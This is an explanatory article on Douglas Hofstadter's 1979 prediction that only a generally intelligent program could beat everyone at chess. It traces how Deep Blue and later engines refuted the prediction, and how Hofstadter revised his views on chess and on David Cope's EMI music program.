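# Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that chess mastery would require general intelligence

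## What Hofstadter predicted in 1979, and why

In 1979 the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about how a mind could arise from matter that only follows rules. Near the end he guessed that no program built only to play chess would ever beat every human player. He thought any program that did so would have general intelligence, the ability to think and learn across many unrelated subjects, as people do. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still discuss the prediction, partly because Hofstadter knew the field and gave reasons for his guess, so they can examine which of those reasons failed.

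The book, which won a Pulitzer Prize in 1980, covers mathematical logic, Escher's drawings, Bach's canons, DNA and Zen. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis identifies one theme that runs through all of it: a thinker needs to move between working inside a system of rules and reasoning about that system from outside. Hofstadter believed that machines could think. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis under him, records in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that he regarded the people who called AI impossible as "the enemy". He saw the brain as matter obeying physical law, which a computer could in theory simulate, but he expected the work to take far longer than his own lifetime.

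### The prediction

Hofstadter's chess prediction appears in "Ten Questions and Speculations", a list that closes one of the book's last chapters. (It is on page 678 in some printings and a few pages later in others.) He called his replies "my personal opinions" rather than answers, and wrote that they might change as he learned more and as AI developed. Another item on the list concerned music.

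Hofstadter asked, "Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone?" and answered "No." He allowed that programs able to beat anyone might come, but said they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than "exclusively chess players", and "just as temperamental as people". Such a program might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." His reason was that real intelligence depends on a "total overview capacity", a programmed ability to "jump out of the system" about as well as people can. Once a program had that ability, he wrote, nobody could contain it any longer.

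That short passage makes four claims:

1. No program that only plays chess will beat everyone.
2. A program that does beat everyone will have general intelligence.
3. Such a program will be as temperamental as a person, and may prefer to discuss poetry.
4. Real intelligence requires an overview capacity, the ability to jump out of the system.

Claims 1 and 2 are about chess. A single narrow program (one that can do only the task it was built for) refutes both if it beats the best human player. Claim 2 is slightly stronger, because a program that played unbeatable chess and also processed payroll would refute claim 2 but be consistent with claim 1.

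Claims 3 and 4 describe what a generally intelligent program would be like, so a narrow chess champion doesn't test them. They also support the first two claims less than they seem to. The overview capacity explains why an intelligent program might get bored with chess, but not why winning at chess should require that capacity. That would follow only if beating everyone at chess takes real intelligence. Hofstadter's answer assumes this, and he argues for it elsewhere in the book.

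Hofstadter used "jumping out of the system" to mean stepping back from a task to consider the task itself, including whether to continue it. Early in the book he calls it "an inherent property of intelligence that it can jump out of the task", and some four hundred pages later he finds the same drive behind all progress in art and music, and behind television commercials. The blog post *AGI* (2024) quotes the two passages together. One of his examples is the weakest program in a Canadian chess tournament, which lost every game but could recognise a hopeless position and resign, while its rivals played on to checkmate. Hofstadter was charmed by this, and granted that the program had a preprogrammed way of leaving the system of making chess moves.

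### How a chess program of the 1970s chose a move

Chess programs of the period relied on look-ahead search. They generated possible moves, the replies to those moves, and further replies, then compared the resulting positions. Programmers measured the depth of a search in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The historian Nathan Ensmenger describes the procedure in full in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011).

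The program builds a tree of moves from the current position. The first ply holds its own candidate moves, the second holds the opponent's replies, and so on to whatever depth the hardware allows. The program then applies an evaluation function to the positions at the bottom of the tree. This is a formula that scores how good a position is for one side. A common version counts 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and adds something for control of important squares. Positive totals favour White and negative totals favour Black.

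The program then works backwards. A position is worth the highest score among the positions that can follow it if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. Programmers call this rule minimax. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −1, and the replies to B lead to +1 and 0. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0. The program plays B, even though only A could lead to the highest score, +3.

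The tree of possible chess games is too large for any machine ever to search completely. Ensmenger's averages of 38 legal moves per ply and 84 plies per game give a number of possible games more than 130 digits long. Even a shallow search grows quickly. Two plies produce 1,444 positions, four produce about two million, and each additional ply multiplies the number by 38.

A shortcut called alpha–beta pruning finds the same move as the full search with much less work. In the example above, suppose the program has already calculated that B is worth 0. It turns to A, and the first reply it examines scores −1. It can drop A without examining the other reply, because Black can already hold White to −1 or less, which is worse for White than the 0 that B guarantees. At its best, pruning cuts the number of final positions to roughly the square root of the full count, so each further ply multiplies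 the work by about six instead of 38.

Even with pruning, a search must stop at some depth, so a position may score well at the last ply examined but lead to disaster one ply later. Programmers call this the horizon effect, and they wrote extra routines to search unsettled positions a little deeper.

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon, in the first published article on programming a computer for chess, described two ways of keeping the tree manageable. Type A examines nearly every line to a fixed depth. This is brute force, which relies on examining very many positions quickly, with little selection among them. Type B follows only the promising lines, as a human master does, so it needs a way to identify them. Shannon preferred Type B and expected a Type A program to be "both slow and a weak player". But he described only a Type A program in detail, and that was the kind that became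 common. It was easy to write, robust, and stronger on faster computers. Its chess knowledge was almost entirely in the evaluation function. Ensmenger reports that programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0, a brute-force program from Northwestern University, won the main American computer tournament in the early 1970s.

### How well the programs played

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early AI forecasts, also lists Simon's prediction from the same talk that computers would write music that critics valued within the decade. Both deadlines passed. Hofstadter joked elsewhere in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that people used to put a computer champion ten years away, and ten years later it was still more than ten years away.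 He drew "Hofstadter's Law" from this, that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's Law.

Simon and Hofstadter both tied chess mastery to general intelligence, but they disagreed about when machines would achieve it. Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence, and wrote in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". He expected thinking machines soon because he expected a chess champion soon, whereas Hofstadter thought a chess champion was remote because general intelligence was. Shannon had been more careful, writing in 1950 that a machine that played good chess would force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

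Results in computer chess supported the sceptics through the 1960s and most of the 1970s. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish international master, bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, the latest program in the Northwestern series. The psychologist Eliot Hearst (1977), in *Man and machine*, opened a chapter on computer chess with Simon's forecast, followed by a 1975 verdict from another psychologist, Earl Hunt: "Today's chess programs are trivial opponents for master players".

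On the US Chess Federation's scale, a player rated 200 points above another can expect to score about 75 percent of the points. Peter Frey recalls in *CHESS 4.5 and CHESS 4.6* that early in 1976 the Northwestern programmers, David Slate and Larry Atkin, estimated their program's rating at about 1800. He also recalls that very few informed people would have bet on any program against a player rated above 2000. World champions were rated around 2700.

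The programs were also lopsided. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977), a report on a computer tournament in Toronto, described machines that could examine up to a million variations a move and outplay their own programmers in tactical complications, but that handled position and the spatial relations between pieces poorly. The experts it quoted disagreed about what would come next. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who was writing a chess program himself, pointed out that computers, unlike people, don't tire. Edward Lasker, aged 92 and the first master to have played a computer, replied that some thoughts can't be programmed.

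### The argument from human players

Hofstadter's reasons for siding with Lasker came from psychology, and first of all from the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot. Starting around the end of the 1930s, de Groot showed players unfamiliar positions from real games, asked them to choose a move while thinking aloud, and wrote down what they said. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978), the second English edition of the resulting book, names the grandmasters and masters who took part and prints the records of their sessions. The grandmasters chose better moves than the weaker players by quickly seeing what sort of position it was and considering a handful of sensible continuations. They generally didn't examine more moves or look further ahead than the weaker players did.

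A second experiment tested perception directly. De Groot showed players a position for a few seconds, took it away, and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, reports that Max Euwe, a former world champion, could reproduce a complicated middlegame position of perhaps 25 pieces without error after seeing it for five to ten seconds. Weaker players did progressively worse, with a sharp drop below master level.

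Perhaps masters simply have better memories? A later control experiment tells against that. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, when experimenters scattered the same number of pieces over the board at random, masters rebuilt the position no better than anyone else. So the advantage depends on the position making sense as chess. Masters take in familiar groups of pieces, or "chunks", as single items. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tried to measure the chunks, which is awkward, because the process is too fast for players to describe and eye movements reveal only the general area a player is looking at. (This is the same Simon who had forecast the computer champion.)

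Hofstadter retells these experiments around pages 285 and 286 of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He compares a master's perception to a filter, because a master doesn't see bad moves, much as an amateur doesn't see illegal ones. He also observes that programs had gradually come to look further ahead than masters do, without a sudden leap in strength. A human expert could still beat the best programs comfortably.

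Hearst supplied the argument that led Hofstadter from there to a forecast. He worked at Indiana University, where Hofstadter later worked too, and the two became friends. *Chess Book Review VA102* describes Hearst as a skilled player and chess columnist who assessed the programs from a player's perspective. According to Mitchell, his main argument was that chess programs would never reach the level of the best humans without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts, and this persuaded Hofstadter.

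Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The best human players choose moves mainly by recognising kinds of position, and search comparatively little.
2. That recognition draws on a general ability to perceive patterns and form abstract concepts.
3. Existing chess programs search a great deal and have no such ability.
4. No program can reach the top without it.
5. So a program that beats everyone will have the general ability, and will not be a chess player only.

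The evidence for the first premise was good but open to dispute. In the 1980s, the psychologist Dennis Holding argued that strong players do search deeper than weak ones and that de Groot's followers had understated this. The third premise was plainly true of the leading programs.

### Where the argument is weak

The fourth premise does not follow from the first three. De Groot found out how people play chess well. People have to rely on recognition because they think slowly, forget easily, and can examine perhaps a few dozen positions before they must move. His experiments are not evidence about what a machine could do by examining millions. The conclusion needs a separate reason to think that search, however fast, cannot reach the level of a champion.

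Hofstadter did have some evidence, since deeper search had so far brought no leap, but by the late 1970s this was already changing. When Slate and Atkin moved their program to a supercomputer, it surprised everyone by winning a tournament against human players. The program understood chess no better than before, but the faster machine let it look slightly further ahead, and that was enough to win. Levy won his bet in 1978 but lost one of the games to a program that worked by brute force. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, had already lost to the program MacHack in the 1960s.

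Programmers had tried to make software play chess the way humans do, with poor results. According to Dr. Dobb's, programmers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who wanted to imitate the psychology of masters relied heavily on de Groot's book. An early program in this style, NSS, took more than an hour to make a move. By the time Hofstadter was writing, brute-force programs had proved stronger than those that imitated human play.

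Later measurements found that searching one ply deeper raised a program's rating by 200 points or more. At 200 points a ply, a program rated 1800 needed four or five more plies to match a champion rated 2700. If each ply takes six times as much work as the one before, that required a computer between a thousand and ten thousand times faster. This estimate is crude, since pruning is never perfect and the gains shrink as the search gets deeper, and the measurements came too late for Hofstadter to use. Still, engineers could expect to close a gap of that size by building faster machines.

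The second premise would also be doubtful even if machines had needed to recognise positions as people do. The random-board experiment showed that a master's perceptual advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. This suggests that the advantage comes from a large store of knowledge about chess, and a program could in principle have that knowledge and nothing else. Ordinary experience also suggested that chess skill is narrow. In a 1983 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck remarked that the early AI researchers might have paid attention to "all the brilliant chess players who are otherwise not exceptional", and to the brilliant people who play mediocre chess.

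The filter comparison is open to a related objection. A Daily Kos commentary on the book points out that the best players sometimes find a move that looks completely wrong but turns out to be brilliant. Perception that hides bad-looking moves will also hide some of these, while a program that examines every move will not.

Davis writes that the prediction seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979, though he cautions that this may be hindsight. Informed people went on believing something close to it. A writer in Standpoint describes coming away from a game in the late 1980s convinced that Levy was right and that no computer would ever be stronger than the best human players.

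## How Deep Blue refuted the prediction

Deep Blue began as a student project, which Hsu's talk *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* dates to 1985 at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988, a version called Deep Thought reached the strength of a grandmaster, the highest title in chess. The project moved to IBM the next year. Hsu designed the chips, though he admitted to knowing "close to nothing about chess".

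### What the machine consisted of

Deep Blue chose its moves by look-ahead search, as the programs of the 1970s had. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), in *Deep Blue*, attribute its success to special chess chips, many processors searching at once, deeper search of selected lines, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. In the 1997 version, the parts worked together like this:

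1. In the opening, Deep Blue could play a stored move without searching. Grandmasters had prepared a book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Where the book ran out, a record of 700,000 grandmaster games gave a bonus to moves that strong players had favoured.
2. Otherwise, one of the machine's 30 processors searched the first few plies and shared out the resulting positions among the others, which searched a few plies further.
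3. The processors then passed their positions to 480 chess chips, which searched the last few plies. Each chip generated moves and scored positions directly in its circuits, at two million or more positions a second.
4. The machine searched forcing lines deeper than the rest. If a check left only one sensible reply, for example, it extended that line, which reduced the risk of stopping one ply before a disaster.
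5. At the end of each line, the evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 features of the position. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square.
6. Once only five pieces were left, Deep Blue could look up the result in endgame tables, which give the outcome of every such position with best play.

Popular accounts usually put Deep Blue's speed at 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report speeds close to that only for quiet positions. In sharp positions the speed fell to about 100 million, and the average over the longer searches of the 1997 match was 126 million.

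Deep Blue's computation produced only chess moves. Davis points out that the machine could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or answer the question "What is checkmate?" Beginners learn in their first lesson that a bishop stays on one color because it moves diagonally. Davis was writing after the 1996 match, but the 1997 machine could not answer such questions either.

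### How far it could look ahead

Suppose a position offers about 35 legal moves, a common round figure slightly below Ensmenger's 38. At 200 million positions a second, a machine can search 3.6 × 10¹⁰ positions in three minutes. Searching every line to six plies takes 35⁶, or about 1.8 × 10⁹ positions, and searching to seven plies takes 35⁷, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁰. So a machine that searched every line would get not quite seven plies deep. The measured average of 126 million positions a second gives nearly the same depth.

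Alpha–beta pruning, which skips only lines that cannot affect the choice, roughly doubles that depth. To establish that a move is good, a program must consider every reply, but it needs only one good answer to each. If the program always tries the best move first, the tree branches fully only at every second ply, and the number of positions it must examine at an even depth *d* falls from 35^*d* to about 2 × 35^(*d*/2).

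Searching twelve plies then means examining about 3.7 billion final positions, which takes 18 seconds at full speed. Searching thirteen means examining about 66 billion, which takes five and a half minutes. The usual rule of thumb, that perfect pruning doubles the depth, gives about 13 plies for a three-minute search. No program always tries the best move first, since that would require having already found it, but good ones come close. Campbell and colleagues put Deep Blue's average at 12.2 plies in three minutes, and it searched forcing lines more deeply.

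For the 1970s, the same calculation using Sports Illustrated's figure of up to a million variations a move gives a search depth of just under 4 plies without pruning and just under 8 with perfect pruning. Deep Blue examined some 36,000 times as many positions, which adds nearly six plies with perfect pruning. That is more than the four or five plies that had separated a program rated 1800 from a world champion.

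Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points, when they planned the hardware. A factor of 36,000 is about four and a half tenfold increases, which implies a gain of roughly 900 to 1,100 points. Added to 1800, that gives 2700 to 2900, a range that includes Kasparov's peak rating of 2851.

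The agreement is partly luck. Programs improved while computers got faster, so a correlation across six decades can't fully separate the two effects. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 PC would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could have done much of what IBM did with special chips. But that software also plays only chess, so it doesn't support Hofstadter's prediction.

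### The matches of 1996 and 1997

Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the first game, then won three and drew two, for a 4–2 victory.

IBM spent the next 15 months improving Deep Blue. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times report, the team doubled the machine's calculating power but put most of its effort into chess knowledge. The American grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined full-time and played position after position against the machine, looking for the kinds it misjudged.

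Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, describes the May 1997 rematch in New York game by game. Kasparov won the first game with a deliberately "anticomputer" style, building up slowly behind his pawns because programs were thought to plan badly. In the second, he offered a pawn that he expected any computer to take, but Deep Blue declined it and continued its own attack. Kasparov, shaken, resigned, and the next day people following the match online found that he could have drawn. The next three games were draws. In the sixth, he chose an opening he had not played since 1982, played two moves in the wrong order and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

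### Why one machine was enough

Hofstadter's two claims about chess are universal, so a single exception refutes them. Deep Blue could only play chess, so if it could beat every human player, it was such an exception.

Kasparov once reasoned much as Hofstadter did. Hoekenga quotes him in 1989 as saying that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and concluding, "That's impossible." By 2010 he had changed his mind. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he called Deep Blue "only intelligent the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent".

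The prediction failed because Hearst was wrong that a program could not reach the top without a general ability to perceive patterns. IBM's team had tried to give Deep Blue something like this ability by adapting a program that detects similarities between genetic sequences. They hoped the machine could spot a resemblance to an earlier grandmaster game and apply the grandmaster's reasoning. It didn't work, because moving one piece by one square can change everything about a position. "Chess is just too chaotic," said Joe Hoane, one of the programmers. The team dropped the idea, and Deep Blue won without it.

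The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputes the contrast between man and machine that this account depends on. Writing in MIT Technology Review (2007), he argues that Kasparov's brain is itself a massively parallel search engine, with very good methods for ignoring unpromising lines. He says nobody knows how the brain does this, so calling it "insight" explains nothing. He may be right about the brain, since de Groot's experiments concerned the moves that players consciously consider and can't rule out a great deal of unconscious computation. The refutation holds either way, because it depends on whether Deep Blue could do anything besides play chess, not on how closely its methods resembled Kasparov's.

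Deep Blue did not refute Hofstadter's other two claims, about temperament and jumping out of the system. It had no general intelligence, so its lack of moods is no evidence about machines that have it. Dennett notes that computers could not be bored or embarrassed, and that they didn't know when to accept a draw. He describes offering a draw, accepting one or resigning as the one decision that opens chess to the outside world, where "there are things more important than chess to think about". Programmers can imitate that decision with an arbitrary rule, or let the machine's handlers make it.

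### Can six games against one man settle it?

By itself, the 1997 result is weak evidence that a machine can beat anyone. If two players are equal and draw half their games, each will still win a six-game match about 39 percent of the time. Kasparov also lost one game he could have drawn and another because of a mistake in the opening.

Kasparov also complained about the conditions. After the second game he suspected that a human had intervened, and he demanded printouts of the machine's analysis. IBM refused during the match but handed them over the day after it ended. Benjamin explained that nobody expects a human opponent to reveal his thinking during a match. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) also records Kasparov's complaint that he had not been able to study Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM had prepared openings with him in mind. None of that preparation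 came up in play. IBM then closed the project, so Kasparov never got his third match.

The complaint about secrecy seems fair. The suspicion of cheating has no real evidence behind it, and some evidence against it. Kasparov's own computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, found that Fritz, a commercial program with a thousandth of Deep Blue's power, chose 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within about a minute, and most of the others if left running for hours. It failed to find perhaps one move in a hundred.

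Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as champion, drew a match with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003, so a defender of Hofstadter could still have argued that the matter was open. Kramnik lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006, and top players largely stopped playing such matches on equal terms. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that the machines' superiority "had always been just a matter of time", and that a $50 program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters.

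The gap between programs and humans has since become enormous. Thompson and colleagues give the best program of July 2021 a rating of 3547, against a human record of 2882 set by Magnus Carlsen. Taken literally, the 665-point difference means that Carlsen at his best would score about 2 percent against the program. The exact figure is unreliable because programs now play mostly against each other for their ratings, but they are clearly stronger than humans. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, say the version they released in 2026 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. On the best hardware it examines over 500 million positions a second, only two and a half times Deep Blue's top typical speed, so most of its advantage over Deep Blue must come from better software.

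Since level games are no longer interesting, people now test themselves against programs that start with pieces missing. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, won one and lost 13 of 16 blitz games against a version of the program Leela Chess Zero that started without a knight. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games, without a win. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, also by Kaufman, reports that Nakamura lost a match 9.5 to 4.5 even when the program started without a rook instead.

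Blitz favours the machine because people blunder when short of time, so slow games are closer. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that Leela, playing without a rook against strong club players and masters, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman, who helps run these matches, estimates that a grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even in slow games against a program missing a knight. The very best players could therefore expect to win at those odds. Hofstadter's question was about ordinary chess, where both sides start with all their pieces and the best humans have no realistic chance.

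### Whose knowledge was it?

Deep Blue also relied a good deal on human experts. "We programmed it to play like a grandmaster," said C.J. Tan, who managed the project. Benjamin noticed, for instance, that Deep Blue exchanged pawns too early when it could clear a file (a column of the board) for its rook. The rook was already well placed behind the pawns, so the exchange could wait. Hoane changed the evaluation function to award points for the rook before the file was open.

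Hofstadter's prediction was about what the program would be like, so the general intelligence of the grandmasters and programmers who worked on Deep Blue does not support it. Intelligent people write every program, and if their intelligence counted, payroll software would be generally intelligent too. The knowledge about rooks and pawns that Benjamin put into the machine was of no use to it for anything but chess.

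AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind announced in 2017, did without even the human-written evaluation functions that earlier programs relied on. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, explain that AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned to judge positions by playing against itself. It uses a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, to estimate which moves in a position are promising and who is likely to win. A search uses those estimates to decide which lines to follow. After each batch of games, training adjusts the numbers so that the estimates better match the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional program, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

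AlphaZero bears on Hearst's argument in a way that Deep Blue does not, because it relied heavily on recognising which positions mattered. It depended on this far more than Stockfish did, and examined roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. In that respect it played more like de Groot's masters, so Hearst was right that recognising patterns is a powerful way to play chess. But Hearst and Hofstadter also assumed that such recognition draws on a general ability, and AlphaZero's does not, because its chess network learned only patterns in chess positions.

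AlphaZero is nevertheless a harder case for the refutation because the same learning method also mastered Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and beat the leading programs in both. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and what one network learned did not help another. Canaan and colleagues relay the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's criticism that AlphaZero could not handle a change to a game's rules without further training, and that people had to supply both the rules and the search method. A person who plays chess well can try a new variant immediately, though perhaps not brilliantly.

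Hofstadter claimed that no program built only for chess would beat everyone, and that a program able to beat everyone would have general intelligence. Whether AlphaZero contradicts one or both claims depends on what counts as the program. Each trained network, with its search, plays a single game, so the chess version is another exception to both. If the whole system counts as one program, it is consistent with the first claim but still refutes the second, because its three board games are a much narrower range than what a person can learn.

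## What Hofstadter has said since

Hofstadter gave up the chess prediction more than a year before Kasparov lost a match. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game in Philadelphia but lost the match, the New York Times asked several experts what the result meant, in a story the Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Hofstadter called the machine's one win "a watershed event", but said it had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

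With this he dropped the assumption behind both of his claims about chess, that beating everyone takes real intelligence. He kept his view of what intelligence is, and also Hearst's view of how people play, since a computer that wins by a different method is not evidence against it.

Other people in the same story drew different conclusions. Three claims were now in conflict: that playing chess at Kasparov's level takes thought, that Deep Blue could nearly do it, and that Deep Blue did not think. Herbert Simon rejected the claim that Deep Blue did not think. He admitted that he had not foreseen how much brute force would matter, but said that Deep Blue also discarded useless moves, as people do, and that he would call what it did thinking. The philosopher John Searle, who denies that computation alone can produce thought, rejected the claim that chess at Kasparov's level requires it. He considered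 chess mathematically trivial and a machine that won at it no more important than a pocket calculator.

Hofstadter's verdict on Deep Blue was close to Searle's, even though he counted Searle among the "enemy" who thought AI impossible. They still disagreed about machines in general. Hofstadter told the newspaper that a machine might one day learn from experience and feel things as people do.

According to The Spokesman-Review, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had treated chess as a creative pursuit comparable to composing or writing. Hofstadter now called it "cerebral and intellectual", but said it lacked the emotional depth of music, poetry and literature. He said he would find it terrible if a computer produced music or literature of artistic quality.

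In autumn 1997, a few months after Kasparov's defeat, Hofstadter organised four public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity. The first, on 11 October, covered chess and Go. He invited Hearst, whose argument had persuaded him in the 1970s, and Monroe Newborn, a computer scientist who had developed an early chess program and believed that programs like Deep Blue think. According to Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, all four addressed whether the programs were reproducing human thought in a profound way or using tricks to get similar results. Asking this about chess meant accepting that tricks might be enough to win. Hofstadter had more at stake in the largest symposium, which took two days and was about music.

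### The music prediction and EMI

"Ten Questions and Speculations" also asked whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter quotes his old answer and reconsiders it. He had written that composing programs would produce no new kinds of beauty "for a long time". He had especially scorned the idea that people might soon buy a mass-produced, twenty-dollar music box that composed pieces Chopin or Bach could have written had they lived longer. He thought anyone who expected that had badly misjudged "the depth of the human spirit". He later told Mitchell that he would have staked his life on his speculation.

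UC Santa Cruz's *Can Computers Compose?*, an announcement of a 1996 debate, combines Hofstadter's speculations about chess and music into the claim that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep, original music or become world chess champion. That fairly summarizes the thought behind both, but the music passage Hofstadter quotes is more cautious than the chess one. It includes the phrases "for a long time" and "soon", whereas he set no time limit when he ruled out an unbeatable chess-only program.

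In spring 1995, Hofstadter came across a book by David Cope, a composer at Santa Cruz who had written a program called EMI (Experiments in Musical Intelligence, pronounced "Emmy"). The book included a mazurka, a Polish dance, that EMI had composed in the style of Chopin. Hofstadter played it at the piano, expecting to see through it. He writes in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he knew all 50 or 60 of Chopin's mazurkas very well and had played them dozens of times. He noticed a few glitches, but the piece was new to him and sounded like Chopin. It also seemed to express something, and he would not have doubted its feeling if someone had told him that a person wrote it.

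A composing program had already been troubling Hofstadter for most of a year when he told the New York Times in a 1996 interview that music was different from chess.

To compose with EMI, Cope chose pieces by one composer that were similar in tempo, range and orchestration. The program looked for "signatures", the features that marked the composer's style, then cut the pieces into fragments and recombined them. Hofstadter describes two rules that kept the result coherent. Each voice had to move from note to note much as the voices in the source pieces did, and each fragment had to occupy a position in the new piece similar to its position in the old one. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where neighbouring pieces must fit together and the picture must also make sense. He says he would have paid the method little or no attention if he had only read about it.

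Cope thought human composers did much the same thing, since they mostly recombine sounds they have heard. Before their debate in May 1996, Hofstadter conceded that EMI's music was better than he had ever expected from a program "of such limited focus". He had begun to wonder whether composing was as profound as he had always imagined. But he thought such programs lacked a "motivating core", the emotions and desires that people acquire by living.

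EMI produced new pieces in the manner of dead composers, which is exactly what Hofstadter had scoffed at in 1979 when he imagined a music box doing it. Cope even presented one of EMI's works as the tenth piano sonata that Prokofiev had not lived to finish, which Hofstadter thought close to blasphemy. The rest of the 1979 speculation can still be defended. EMI needed Chopin to write the mazurkas first, so whatever feeling a listener heard in its imitation may have been Chopin's, and a program that recombines an existing style has not obviously found a new kind of beauty.

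### The vote at the Eastman School

Hofstadter lectured widely on EMI. He played his audiences a few short two-part pieces, some by Bach and some by EMI, and had them vote on which were which. Usually about two-thirds recognised the real Bach, and the third who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners.

The best-known vote took place at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, in 1999, according to Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?*. The audience heard two mazurkas, a little-known one by Chopin and one by EMI. Hofstadter reports that nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty took EMI's piece for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's, while Mitchell writes that "many" did. One listener explained that the first piece, which was the Chopin, had grace and charm but lacked Chopin's invention, and that the second was clearly genuine. Kala Pierson, a student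 who had also guessed wrong, remembered a collective gasp when Hofstadter gave the answer.

The Chopin vote is good evidence that trained musicians can be wrong, but weaker evidence about EMI in general, because it tested only one pair of pieces and the mazurka may have been untypical. The Bach votes come from many lectures, so they are probably a better guide, and most of those listeners could tell the difference. Still, someone who believed what Hofstadter wrote in 1979 would not have expected a third of the audience to get it wrong.

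Hofstadter drew up three possible conclusions, all of which he called causes for pessimism:

1. Chopin is a lot shallower than he had thought.
2. Music is a lot shallower than he had thought.
3. The human mind is a lot shallower than he had thought.

The second is what he had said about chess in 1996, now applied to music. He had said it about chess without much distress, but music troubled him more because he had always taken his favourite pieces as "direct soul-to-soul messages". He was disturbed by the thought that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might produce the same music. He explained that he had no objection to the idea that people are machines, which he had believed for years.

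### From "so what?" to "dead wrong"

In a January 2007 interview, Hofstadter said he would not have predicted that "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" would defeat the world champion, "but it doesn't matter, it still did it". This is an understatement, since he had predicted the opposite. He added that progress was a little faster than he would have thought, citing a car that had driven itself across the Nevada desert. He still saw nothing that resembled a human mind. The car seemed to him closer to a thermostat, and he thought the chess program had no intelligence at all.

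He was more dismissive in a 2013 profile in The Atlantic, which The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) and Longreads quote. He said Deep Blue plays very good chess, but "so what?", since nobody had learned from it how people play or how Kasparov sees a chessboard. He called programs of this kind "trickery" and said he had wanted no part in them even as a beginner in the field.

This is a reasonable complaint about the aims of AI research, but it doesn't defend the prediction, which was about what a winning program would be like, not how much anyone would learn from it. Hofstadter did learn from Deep Blue that top-level chess can be played without thought, as he said himself in 1996.

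A passage that circulates online under Hofstadter's name makes a similar point. It compares Deep Blue's victory to a computer calculating more digits of pi than a person could, and concludes that chess is more mechanical than people had realised. It may come from one of his essays on EMI, but the attribution is uncertain because at least one published text is a deliberate imitation of his style. *Essay in the Style of Douglas Hofstadter* (Hofstadter, 2009) presents an article as the output of a program that had analysed two of his books and recombined their style, followed by his own comments. The passage is consistent with what he said in 1996, but it shouldn't count as further evidence of his views until someone finds the original.

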